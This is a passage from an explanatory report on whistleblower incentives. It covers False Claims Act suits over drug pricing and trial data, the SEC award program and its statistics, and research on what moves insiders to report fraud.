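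Lilly did this from 2005 to 2017. The courts found that the $10 could not be a service fee, because Lilly received the money instead of paying it, and because pharmacies ultimately paid it. In August 2022 a jury put Medicaid's loss at $61.2 million. The judge tripled that to $183.7 million, and penalties added almost $10 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *High Court Rejects Eli Lilly’s Challenge to $193 Million Award*. With interest, the total has passed $220 million.

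The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the award in September 2025 and counted Lilly's decision to abandon the practice in 2017 as evidence against the company. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on May 18, 2026, so the judgment stands. Lilly also argued that qui tam suits are unconstitutional, but raised the point too late for the Seventh Circuit to consider. Streck's share is not public, but the statutory range for a case the government declined to join would put it between $55 million and $66 million of a $220 million recovery.

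Whether Lilly's price was a false record in the ordinary sense is debatable, because nobody invented a sale or altered an invoice. In its application to the Supreme Court for more time, Eli Lilly (2026) called the pricing statute "byzantine" and said that officials had told manufacturers only to make "reasonable assumptions". It added that several other companies had reached the same conclusion about the payments. A company statement in The Indiana Lawyer's *Lilly rebuffed by Supreme Court on $194M Medicaid award* said that four federal judges had found its interpretation reasonable. The jury nevertheless found that Lilly had acted with the knowledge the Act requires, which can include recklessness. A wrong classification can cost the public as much as an invented number, but it is harder for an insider to recognise than a backdated laboratory test, because the insider has to understand the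 rules.

### When the government keeps buying

Three suits came much closer than Lilly's to the popular idea of scientific fraud, because insiders in each alleged that someone had falsified the data behind a drug or vaccine. None has produced a recovery for fraud, and no court decided whether the data were false.

Jeff and Sherilyn Campie, former employees of the HIV drug maker Gilead, alleged that the company had used an active ingredient from a Chinese plant before the FDA approved the plant as a supplier, and had then falsified or concealed test results to win that approval. A trial judge dismissed their suit, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in 2017. Gilead argued that the government had kept paying for the drugs after learning of the problems. The judges replied that the two sides disagreed about what officials had known and when, and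 that a company should not be able to defend itself against a fraud suit by citing an approval it had obtained by fraud.

That was about the best ruling a relator with evidence of false test data could hope for, but it helped the Campies little. In late 2018 the government told the Supreme Court that it would ask the trial court to dismiss the suit once the case returned there. The Ninth Circuit had allowed the case to continue so that the parties could find out what the FDA knew. The government had investigated the allegations itself and did not want FDA staff to spend time answering that question. The trial judge dismissed the fraud claims in 2019.

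*Krahling v. Merck* lasted longer and was decided on the evidence. Stephen Krahling and Joan Wlochowski, virologists who had worked in the Merck laboratory that tested its mumps vaccine, sued in 2010. The laboratory was measuring how well blood from vaccinated children could neutralise the virus. The two alleged that Merck added rabbit antibodies to the test and altered counts to support its claim that the vaccine was at least 95% effective. Few relators could have been better placed, since they had seen the testing firsthand and could explain it.

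The government declined to join, and the case continued for 13 years before a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled for Merck in 2023. The main buyer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had known of the allegations for years and kept buying and recommending the vaccine. Under the Supreme Court's *Escobar* rule, that is strong evidence that the alleged falsehood did not matter to the decision to pay. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling in 2024. For most of the period, however, Merck was the only company selling a mumps vaccine in the United States. The CDC's purchases therefore show that it preferred this vaccine to none, but they are weaker evidence that it would have considered a false efficacy figure unimportant.

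Brook Jackson's allegations about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial were the most detailed about paperwork. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2023) summarises her complaint, which accused staff at Ventavia, the contractor that employed her, of altering trial records to hide mistakes. Jackson alleged that when someone asked in one participant's file why the vaccination came before the participant's consent, Ventavia crossed out the question and noted that the recorded consent time was wrong. She also said that she saw an employee change blood-pressure readings, and that documents showing who received the vaccine and who received the placebo were in 1,200 participants' charts, where staff who were not supposed to know could read them.

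In principle, the link between these records and public money was unusually clear. Pfizer's contract promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA approved or authorised the vaccine, and the FDA relied on the trial. Jackson first argued that the companies had falsely certified that they were following the trial protocol and the FDA's rules. The judge rejected this argument in 2023. She then argued that the companies had used fraudulent data to obtain the FDA's authorisation, which triggered the payments.

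The government accepted that this sort of argument can succeed. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in FindLaw's *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, it said that a company that tricks the FDA into approving a product may be liable under the Act. But it said the FDA had not been tricked here because it already knew what Jackson had seen. This was the best argument against her suit, and it was available because she had reported promptly to the regulator, as a public-health official would want. She had called the FDA's hotline on September 25, 2020, and later spoke to its staff for several hours. The FDA authorised the vaccine on December 11.

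The judge let the government end the case in 2024, and the Fifth Circuit later upheld his decision. Officials can meet the standard easily, because they need only a legally sufficient reason to step in. One reason the judge accepted was that officials interpreted the vaccine data differently from Jackson. His order cites a 1998 Ninth Circuit decision that let officials drop a suit with merit because they thought it would harm the citrus industry. Arnold & Porter's *The Dust Settles* (2025) describes another Fifth Circuit ruling, from April 2025, that upheld a dismissal over a relator's objections.

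Officials may well have been right about the vaccine. Ventavia's sites enrolled about 1,500 of the trial's 43,661 participants. If the FDA had excluded all of them, more than 96% of the trial would have remained, and it is hard to believe that a vaccine which appeared 95% effective would have failed. When a false record doesn't change the conclusion drawn from it, the government can reasonably keep buying the vaccine, but then nobody has a financial reason to expose the record.

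### The largest verdict concerned promotion

The largest judgment in the Act's history concerned the marketing of two HIV drugs, Prezista and Intelence, and involved no laboratory data. Former sales representatives for Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that sold the drugs, sued in 2012, accusing the company of paying doctors kickbacks and promoting the drugs for uses outside their FDA-approved labels. Doctors may prescribe a drug for such uses, but the law restricts how companies promote them, and public programs do not always cover them. The government declined to join the suit. The jury rejected the kickback claim but accepted the promotion claim, according to LexBlog.

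Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026) reports that the judge ordered Janssen to pay $360 million in tripled damages and $1.28 billion in penalties for nearly 160,000 false claims. The damages imply an actual loss of $120 million. The penalties come to about $8,000 per claim and make up 78% of the total. Because each reimbursement claim counts separately, a marketing campaign that produces many small bills can cost a company far more than one serious lie in a document that the FDA reads once. If the judgment survived in full, the relators would share at least $410 million, more than eight times what Thakur received.

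The judgment against Janssen may not survive appeal. Janssen told the Third Circuit that no evidence showed that any false statement was material to the government's payment decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal*. At the hearing on March 18, 2026, the judges seemed reluctant to strike down the qui tam provisions but were unsure about the evidence and the jury instructions, as Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP* reports. As of early September, the case was still in mediation.

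### The distance between a record and a payment

The Act applies to a false record only if somebody paid public money because of it. The drug cases suggest that a relator's chances depend heavily on how many official decisions came between the false record and the payment.

Medicaid used a formula to calculate the rebate from the price Lilly reported. No official had to exercise judgment, so Lilly could not argue that officials would have accepted the same rebate had they known the true price. The jury could also calculate the loss to the dollar. In the Ranbaxy and Cidra cases, the government had bought pills that allegedly did not meet their specification. Establishing that a tablet is too weak takes expertise, but the expert is comparing it with a written standard, and a buyer who pays for a tablet that meets the standard and receives a weaker one has plainly lost something.

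Trial data affect federal spending less directly. FDA scientists weigh the data with much other evidence when deciding whether to approve a product, and another agency then decides whether to buy it. Either agency may learn of the allegations and leave its decision unchanged, for reasons that range from confidence in the product to the lack of any alternative. The company can then cite the continued approval or purchases to argue that the alleged falsehoods were not material. Even if a relator overcame that argument, a court would have to decide how much the government had lost by buying a vaccine that worked, though perhaps slightly less well than the company had said.

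The small number of data cases in Public Citizen's counts is poor evidence that drug companies seldom falsify data. It is a better guide to which falsehoods the Act makes worth suing over. Relators' lawyers usually work for a share of the recovery, so they have good reason to turn down a client who can prove that a test result is false but cannot connect it to a bill. Such cases would seldom appear among the settlements.

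A whistleblower's reward can depend as much on when she reports as on what she can prove. Suppose a laboratory technician discovers that her employer has invented stability results for a drug that is still awaiting approval. If she reports it at once and the FDA rejects the application, no public program buys the drug, so there is no false claim and no reward. If she waits until Medicaid has spent $50 million on the drug, she may have a valuable case. The first-to-file rule gives her some reason to hurry once the government has begun to pay, but the Act offers her no reward for preventing the loss before then.

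## How does the SEC program work, and what has it produced?

An insider can qualify for an SEC reward earlier than for one under the False Claims Act, because the government does not have to lose money first. Suppose a technician discovers that the stability results for an unapproved drug were invented. If her employer has told investors that the tests went well, it may already have broken securities law, and she can send the SEC a tip before any public program buys the drug.

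### From a tip to a payment

The whistleblower reports in writing, usually through the SEC's website, and her employer may not use a contract to stop her. The Office of Market Intelligence, a unit of the SEC's enforcement division, screens her tip along with every other complaint and referral. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the SEC (2024) said that this office had 22 attorneys, three accountants and three market surveillance specialists, and that it processed more than 40,000 items in fiscal 2023. (The SEC's fiscal years end on September 30.)

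A promising tip may lead investigators to open a case, or it may go to a team already working on one. Investigators may then ask the whistleblower to explain transactions or suggest witnesses. Many investigations end without an enforcement action. In its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) counted 456 enforcement actions and another 1,095 matters it had investigated and closed.

The SEC can pay an award when an enforcement action results in sanctions above $1 million, which makes it a "covered action". The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower posts a notice of each covered action online, and people who think their tips contributed have 90 days to apply. Staff also ask the investigators whether anyone might qualify, but whistleblowers are responsible for applying on time.

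Lawyers in the whistleblower office then collect statements from the investigators about what the applicant contributed, and recommend an award or a denial. After other SEC lawyers review the recommendation, a panel of enforcement staff issues a preliminary decision, which includes a percentage if the panel favours an award. The applicant can ask the panel to reconsider. The panel's proposed final decision goes to the commissioners who run the agency, and it takes effect after 30 days unless one of them asks for further review. If the SEC denies the claim, the applicant has 30 days to appeal to a federal appeals court.

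The fund that pays the award is called the Investor Protection Fund.

### Who can claim an award

The whistleblower must report voluntarily, meaning before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. An accountant who hands over a second set of books because the SEC demanded it from her has not acted voluntarily.

She must also provide original information, which must come from her own knowledge or analysis and be new to the agency. Knowledge means facts she did not get from public sources, such as what she saw at work. Analysis can start from public documents if it reveals something not generally known, so an outsider may qualify by working out from published accounts that a company's profits are impossible. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), 43 of that year's 47 awards rested at least partly on independent knowledge, and 10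 at least partly on independent analysis. About 62% of the recipients were insiders, and the rest were outsiders, a group that can include investors and competitors.

Finally, the information must have led to the successful case. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 had significantly helped one already under way. The information can also reach the agency through the company. One whistleblower received more than $37 million after persistent complaints inside a company led it to investigate itself and report the misconduct to the SEC. If employees report internally first and then go to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats their information as if it had arrived on the day they told the company.

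A whistleblower can remain anonymous, even to the SEC, by submitting the tip through a lawyer, but she must reveal her identity to the agency before it pays her. With some exceptions, the law forbids the SEC from disclosing anything that could reasonably be expected to identify her. When the agency publishes an award order, it typically removes the case name and the percentage awarded.

The rules generally bar awards to compliance staff, internal auditors and outside accountants who learn of a violation through their work. A company pays these people to find problems so that it can fix them, and a bounty might tempt them to take their findings to the SEC instead. They can still qualify if they reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also qualify 120 days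 after raising the problem with the right senior people.

This exclusion matters a good deal for false records because auditors routinely check one set of figures against another. Under rules like these, a metallurgist who noticed altered test cards could seek a bounty at once, while an internal auditor who found the same cards during a review would usually have to wait four months.

### What a $15 million case and a $25 million case pay

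If the SEC collects $15 million, the legal range of 10% to 30% allows an award of $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Since December 2020, however, the rules have included a presumption in favour of the full 30% when the SEC does not expect the largest possible award to exceed $5 million. The whistleblower in this example can therefore expect $4.5 million unless she took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also depart from the presumption if she gave only limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. In fiscal 2024, it applied the presumption in about 90% of the cases small enough to be eligible.

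If the SEC collects $25 million, the award can range from $2.5 million to $7.5 million. The maximum exceeds $5 million, so the presumption does not apply and the agency has to choose a percentage. The whistleblower needs at least 18% to match what she would have received in the $15 million case.

The cutoff comes at collections of about $16.7 million, and a case that brings in more than that can lead to a smaller award. A whistleblower whose case brings in $16 million would normally get $4.8 million. If it brought in $17 million and the SEC chose 20%, she would get $3.4 million. The SEC is not allowed to reduce the percentage in larger cases merely because the award would be large.

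When the SEC does have to choose a percentage, the significance of the information is a major consideration. The agency also looks at how much the whistleblower helped, whether she used the company's internal reporting system, and how strongly the case serves law enforcement. The law enforcement interest may be high if investors are still losing money or if part of the violation took place abroad, where the SEC has more trouble finding evidence. The 30% limit applies to all whistleblowers in a case together, so the SEC uses the same factors to divide an award among them. In one fiscal 2024 case, the person whose tip started the investigations received about $82 million, and a later whistleblower who helped with one part of them received about $16 million.

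The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed reporting or was involved in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. The penalty for delay probably removes only part of the incentive to let a fraud grow, because a whistleblower who waits while the sanctions double still receives a larger award unless the SEC cuts her percentage by half or more.

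The SEC program pays an award only when the sanctions ordered exceed $1 million, and it bases the award on the money collected. If a false record leads to a $900,000 penalty, the person who exposed it gets nothing from the program, even if the company pays in full.

### Tips and awards by year

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards totaling more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The SEC published its report on that fiscal year on November 16.

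| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from two prolific filers | People awarded | Amount awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | 68 | nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | 47 | about $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | 48 | just over $60 million |
| 2026 | — | — | 65 | over $158 million |

The SEC program has awarded more than $2.4 billion since it began in 2011, a figure reached by adding the last two years to the SEC's earlier totals. In its tally of recipients, the SEC counts a person twice if they receive awards in two separate orders.

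The SEC received 12,322 tips in fiscal 2022. The annual number appears to have more than doubled since then, but the same two people sent nearly 7,000 tips in 2023 and over 14,000 in 2024 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). Arnold & Porter (2024) therefore questioned whether 2024 was a record year. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* put the number of tips from everyone else at about 11,000 in each year and suggested that the program was levelling off.

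The fiscal 2025 figures weaken that suggestion. The two filers sent about 12,000 tips and everyone else sent about 15,000, an increase of more than a third. The increase came in a year when awards were small, and its cause is unclear. Tips can also rise for reasons unrelated to money. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributed part of an earlier increase to a Supreme Court ruling that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they report to the SEC. The ruling gave employees who would otherwise have told only their managers a reason to tell the agency as well.

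These tips are about half of what the SEC receives. It took in 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to Orrick (2026).

Only 11% of whistleblower tips in 2025, roughly 3,000, concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category closest to false records. Market manipulation accounted for 28% and fraudulent investment offerings for 27%. Whistleblowers choose the category themselves, and some tips in other categories must also involve falsified documents, since fraudulent offerings often rely on them. The two prolific filers also affect the percentages. If none of their tips were about disclosures, the share among everyone else's tips would be about 20%.

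A few very large awards explain much of the year-to-year change in the total awarded. One award of $279 million in May 2023, on the SEC's list of its largest, made up nearly half of that year's total. The biggest case of fiscal 2024 accounted for $98 million of that year's $255 million. The total fell in 2025 because there were no huge awards that year. The number of people who received awards rose by one, while the average award fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.3 million. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) nonetheless treats the fall as a decline in the program's activity.

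The usual award is smaller than even those averages suggest. At one point in fiscal 2026, the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, and Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet, calculated that three of them had received nearly 90% of it. Fourteen had received less than $500,000 each. The largest award, more than $50 million, went to someone who helped the SEC early in an investigation of a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

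In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded just over $60 million but paid whistleblowers $170.2 million, much of it for awards made in earlier years. The amount it owed on past awards fell by about $105 million over the year. The Investor Protection Fund still held $318.5 million at the end of the year, so a shortage of money does not explain the small awards.

### More denials

The SEC turns down most people who apply for an award, and the proportion has grown. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from the SEC's letter to Grassley. The number of denials in 2024 is an estimate that assumes every final order that year, other than the 47 awards, was a denial.

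| Fiscal year | Awards | Denials | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 114 | 201 | 36% |
| 2022 | 103 | 151 | 41% |
| 2023 | 68 | 146 | 32% |
| 2024 | 47 | about 116 | about 29% |
| 2025 | 48 | 275 | 15% |

The table shows that the number of awards fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024. It held steady in 2025 while denials more than doubled, which may just mean that the SEC was clearing weak claims faster. Anyone can respond to a notice of a covered action, including people whose tips the investigators never saw. The SEC used its short procedure for straightforward denials to issue 198 preliminary decisions in 2025. It also permanently barred five people from the program that year, a step it can take against anyone who files three or more frivolous claims.

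Troutman Pepper Locke also thought the SEC might be trying to discourage frivolous and duplicate claims, but warned that fewer awards could deter genuine whistleblowers. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represents whistleblowers, described a more troubling kind of denial in the National Law Review (2026). By its account, a whistleblower helped uncover an apparent attempt to mislead a court and escape accountability, and the SEC refused an award on a narrow, technical reading of its rules. The whistleblower did not contest the decision before the full commission. If the firm's description is fair, a whistleblower can give the SEC useful information and still receive no award.

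Wanamaker, a fellow at the same firm, reported that the SEC had denied every claim it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. But by the end of the year it had made 65 awards, more than in either of the previous two years. Smoak, whose firm also represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency stingier than it used to be, but finds that it strongly supports the program.

### How much SEC enforcement depends on paid tips

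The SEC does not publish the share of its cases, or of its sanctions, that began with a tip it later paid for. Outsiders cannot calculate either share exactly because the agency removes case names from its award orders. Its annual totals allow a rough estimate for cases, but not a useful one for sanctions.

The SEC granted awards in 28 covered actions (cases large enough to qualify for an award) in fiscal 2024 and 31 in fiscal 2025. From 2021 to 2023, it posted an average of 166 notices of covered actions a year. If that average is typical, paid tips contributed to about one in six covered actions. This estimate is rough because an award may relate to a case that ended years earlier.

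Paid tips started fewer cases than they contributed to. In fiscal 2024, 57% of award recipients had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination. If the same percentage applied to cases, paid tips would have started about 16 of that year's 28 cases, or roughly one in ten covered actions. This estimate is weaker because several whistleblowers can share one case.

The share is smaller when measured against all enforcement. The SEC filed 303 standalone actions in fiscal 2025, not counting proceedings to bar people from the industry after an earlier conviction or court order. The 31 cases with awards equal about 10% of that number.

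All these estimates leave out tips that helped the SEC but earned no award, perhaps because the sanctions were too small, the whistleblower was ineligible or nobody applied. Paid and unpaid tips together must therefore contribute to more cases than the estimates suggest. But the SEC might have discovered some of the violations without the whistleblowers it paid, so the estimates do not measure how many additional cases the bounty produced.

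Awards must equal 10% to 30% of the money collected, so the $60 million awarded in fiscal 2025 implies that the SEC and other agencies had collected between $200 million and $600 million in those cases. The SEC obtained orders for $17.9 billion that year, so cases with awards might seem to account for only 1% to 3% of sanctions.

The same calculation for fiscal 2026 puts the share at an absurd 48% to 144%. The year's $158 million in awards implies collections of between $527 million and $1.58 billion, but the SEC (2026) obtained orders for only $1.095 billion that year. The comparison is meaningless because the awards and the orders belong to different cases, and order totals vary too much from year to year.

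The drop in orders matters for future whistleblowers because the program pays them a percentage of the financial remedies. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins says those remedies are not the most telling measure of enforcement, and the agency says it has moved away from pursuing record penalties. Even if tips that qualified for awards had led to every case the SEC brought in fiscal 2026, and it collected every dollar, whistleblowers could receive at most about $330 million from that year's sanctions, little more than half of what the SEC awarded in 2023.

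## What makes an insider report, and what stops them?

An insider who finds a false record usually has a fair idea of what she could lose by reporting it, and very little idea of what she might be paid. A simple inequality sets out her choice. She reports if

p × r × F × d + M > q × L

F is the money the government collects because of her report, r is her share of it, and p is the chance that her report leads to any collection. The discount d is a number below 1 that accounts for the wait, since $1 million in five years is worth less than $1 million today. M is the dollar value she places on doing right. It can be thought of as the least she would accept to keep quiet if reporting carried no risk and no reward. The terms that weigh against reporting are q, the chance of retaliation, and L, the damage it would do to her career.

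A bounty affects r. Anti-retaliation law affects q, and also L if it restores lost pay. How quickly and competently officials handle reports affects d and p, which are much harder to set by statute.

### How a $5 million award can be worth less than the risk

Suppose a laboratory manager finds that her employer has falsified test records (all the figures here are invented). If the government collects $25 million and gives her 20%, she receives $5 million. She thinks she has a 10% chance of receiving the award and expects to wait five years for it. At a discount rate of about 10% a year, the discount factor d is roughly 0.6, so the award is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × $25 million × 0.6, or $300,000, to her today.

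She also thinks there is an even chance that her employer will find out and force her out of the industry, which would cost her $900,000 in future earnings, so her expected loss is $450,000. Despite the $5 million headline figure, she will report only if doing the right thing is worth more than $150,000 to her.

Any one of the following changes would close the gap.

| Change | Value of the award today | Expected career loss |
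|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Her share rises from 20% to 30% | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Her chance of an award rises from 10% to 15% | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| The wait falls from five years to one | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| The chance of retaliation falls from one in two to one in three | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The SEC can't pay more than 30%, so r can't rise if the award is already at that cap, though the other terms could rise a lot. Even the 10% chance is optimistic for an ordinary SEC tip, because the agency makes few awards compared with the number of tips it receives. An insider with documents has better odds than one with only a suspicion, but she can't know how much better.

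The inequality probably makes reporting look more attractive than it is. It treats a one-in-ten chance of $5 million as equal to a certain $500,000, and most people with a mortgage would much prefer the certain sum. It also leaves out taxes, legal fees and the work of helping investigators.

### What happened to 26 relators in drug cases

The best account of these hardships is *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010). With help from the Justice Department, the researchers identified 17 qui tam cases against drug manufacturers that settled between January 2001 and March 2009. They interviewed 26 of the 42 relators in those cases, for a median of 40 minutes each. Twenty-two of the 26 were insiders, employed by the company they sued, and four were outsiders. Most of the cases concerned prices, kickbacks or promotion,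 although one company had allegedly falsified test results to make patients look like candidates for its drug.

A new job or a promotion was the trigger for 16 of the 22 insiders. The Bradken metallurgist who found the altered test cards was also new to the records. People who have worked around a fraud for years may have stopped noticing it, or may have reasons not to look.

Eighteen insiders first tried to fix the problem inside the company. Managers told four of them that the conduct was legal, and dismissed the complaints of 12 and ordered them to follow instructions. These complaints later hurt some of the insiders. Even while a qui tam suit is under seal, a company that learns of an investigation can easily guess who started it if one employee has been complaining for months. An insider who raises the matter internally first, as most companies ask, therefore increases her own q.

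Eighteen of the 22 also described pressure from the company after they complained. Five lost their jobs, and five said the company had blackballed them with other employers. Some of the pressure was hard to prove as retaliation. One sales representative's managers gave her more difficult doctors and a more distant territory. Such changes can make a sales target impossible to meet and give the company a pretext for dismissal. Four described inducements, including an attempted promotion and offers of money. The False Claims Act prohibited retaliation throughout this period, but Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that its protections were not fully effective.

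The financial consequences were devastating for at least eight insiders. One couldn't find work, sold two houses, lost a retirement account and had cars repossessed. Thirteen relators reported stress-related health problems, including shingles, panic attacks and insomnia, and six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry after the settlement, though some of the other 20 may have left for unrelated reasons. All four outsiders kept their jobs, and none reported similar problems.

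The work was demanding. Fifteen relators took an active part in the investigation, doing things such as recording conversations with colleagues or copying files. One estimated spending thousands of hours over five years. Cases lasted 4.9 years on average. Ten relators described conflict with government investigators.

All 26 eventually received money. After legal fees and taxes, the amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million in 2009 dollars. Most thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. One said he "should have taken the bribe". But 22 felt that what they had done was important for ethical, psychological or spiritual reasons, which suggests that M was large for them and that the money had not replaced it.

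### Did the money really not matter?

Every relator said the bounty had not motivated them to take part in the suit. Eleven cited integrity, seven cited public safety or altruism, seven cited bringing wrongdoers to justice, and five cited self-protection. Some gave more than one reason.

Lawyers who defend companies criticized the study. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed it as "really a summary of conversations". Gibson Dunn (2011) found its conclusion about motives difficult to accept and pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that had reported several drug makers and received $155.6 million from settlements in December 2010. That example is a fair rebuttal to the claim that money never motivates relators, but it is weaker evidence about employees, because a company that sues other companies has no job with them to lose. Its q ×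 L is close to zero, so even a small bounty can exceed it.

Kesselheim and colleagues warned that people may misremember or give answers that make them look good. They also noted that they studied only cases that the Justice Department took up and that ended in payment, so people whose suits failed may have fared worse.

Selection also affects what we can learn about motives from the study. When the expected award is worth less than the expected career loss, only people with a high M will report. Interviews with relators would then find mostly principled people, even if a larger or more certain award would have led many of their colleagues to report. The researchers did not interview the colleagues who kept quiet, who are the people a bounty has to persuade.

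One finding does support the relators' account. Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a qui tam suit. The rest went to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or filed after encouragement from family or friends. But the bounty could have mattered even to someone who had never heard of it, because an unemployed sales representative with no share of a recovery to offer might not have found a lawyer to take her case.

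Larger samples also point to moral motives. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis by James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz of survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees. Moral concerns figured more prominently in reporting than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with recognition and rewards at work. But these were ordinary workplace rewards, which are a poor guide to the effect of a multimillion-dollar award. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) also reports moral motives in at least 87% of its 30 well-known cases, and retaliation in 57% to 67%.

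The inequality omits the harm that insiders can suffer by staying silent. The five relators who were protecting themselves show this, and one of them feared taking the blame if the company's executives were caught. The expected loss from staying silent belongs on the left-hand side, and a legislator can increase it by punishing insiders who say nothing. In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared fines for insiders who stayed silent, rewards for those who reported, and simple commands to report. All three increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. People harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or had profited.

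### What a reward does in the laboratory

Interviews with relators leave out the people who stayed silent, but an experiment can include them. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran one with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed "firms" of one manager and two employees, while six others in each session played the public. To build some loyalty, the experimenters first had the members of each firm earn money together by solving sums and guessing whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted a picture.

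The manager could then break the law. Doing so doubled a fund that the firm shared, so the employees gained too, but it took $1 from each member of the public. Employees decided in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

The researchers varied three things. Some employees would receive a $5 reward for reporting, which left them $2.50 better off. Some knew that members of the public could send them a smiling, neutral or frowning face afterwards. In some sessions, the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money. The table gives the percentage of employees willing to report.

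| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of the harm, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 34 employees, but the three increases are too large to attribute to chance.

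Butler and colleagues suspected that payment might reduce public approval of whistleblowers by making them seem greedy rather than heroic, but they found no sign of this. When the public knew of the harm, the prospect of being judged increased reporting only if there was also a reward. No members of the public who knew that a whistleblower had been paid sent a frowning face to show disapproval.

When the public did not know of the harm, the prospect of being judged reduced reporting by about 16 points. The employees apparently expected people to see them as disloyal. They were wrong, since more than 70% of the responses in those sessions, counting non-replies, were smiles. Evidently, an insider who misjudges public opinion can be deterred from reporting. The same may happen with false regulatory records, since many of them do harm that outsiders cannot see.

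The reward had no apparent effect in the setting where the public knew of the harm but could not respond to the whistleblower. There, 23% of employees reported without a reward and 21% with one. This result is harder to explain. The researchers speculated that visible harm had already given people a moral reason to report, which the payment then displaced, but they had not designed the experiment to test that idea.

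The experiment isolates the effect of a reward by removing most of what makes reporting hard. The reward was certain, the wait was short and nobody risked their career. In the inequality, p and d were both close to 1 and L was a few dollars. The results are good evidence that money can persuade people to report when they would otherwise stay silent, but they don't show how large an award would have to be to persuade someone who is risking $900,000.

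*Whistleblower Protection*, another laboratory experiment, by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, found that protecting employees from retaliation led them to report more misbehaviour. The protection also led to unfounded claims, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. A law that lowers q may therefore lower p for people whose claims are true.

### When money drives out moral motives

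If money drives out moral motives, a reward lowers M. Someone who would gladly report a fraud out of conscience might feel grubby doing it for cash. The reward backfires if it reduces M by more than the expected payment it adds. A smaller reduction would only make the reward less effective than it looks, so evidence that payment makes people uncomfortable does not by itself prove that payment reduces reporting.

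Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found a case where it did. He worked with Afghanistan's Ministry of Education, which had a serious problem with absent teachers. In a confidential telephone survey, he asked 2,040 employees at 151 schools to report on their colleagues' attendance. He offered a randomly chosen group a payment for each colleague they reported absent. Separately, he told some employees that the ministry might see their reports and punish absentees, and promised the others that it would not.

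| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might be punished | 15% reported someone | 10% reported someone |
| Colleagues would not be punished | 6% reported someone | 12% reported someone |

Without payment, employees were more than twice as likely to report when a report could have consequences, evidently because many of them wanted the ministry to act. Payment cut reporting by about a third in that group and nearly doubled it in the group whose reports could hurt nobody. Because both groups were offered the same amount, Fiorin could rule out that the payments were too small to interest anyone, or that people refuse on principle to sell information about colleagues. The employees seem to have objected to being paid to get a colleague punished. In a later survey, 42% thought unpaid reporting was wrong and 69% had reservations about paid reporting. The payments reduced reporting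 only in schools where most employees opposed them.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory game, because real people were deciding whether to inform on real colleagues. But the Afghan teachers probably had unusually strong moral reservations about taking money to inform, because the schools were often in small, close communities and the person who would suffer was a fellow teacher who had missed work. An engineer who reports that executives have falsified a safety record is in a different position, at least if the company pays the penalty. Her position is closer to the teachers' if a junior colleague who typed in the false numbers is likely to lose his job.

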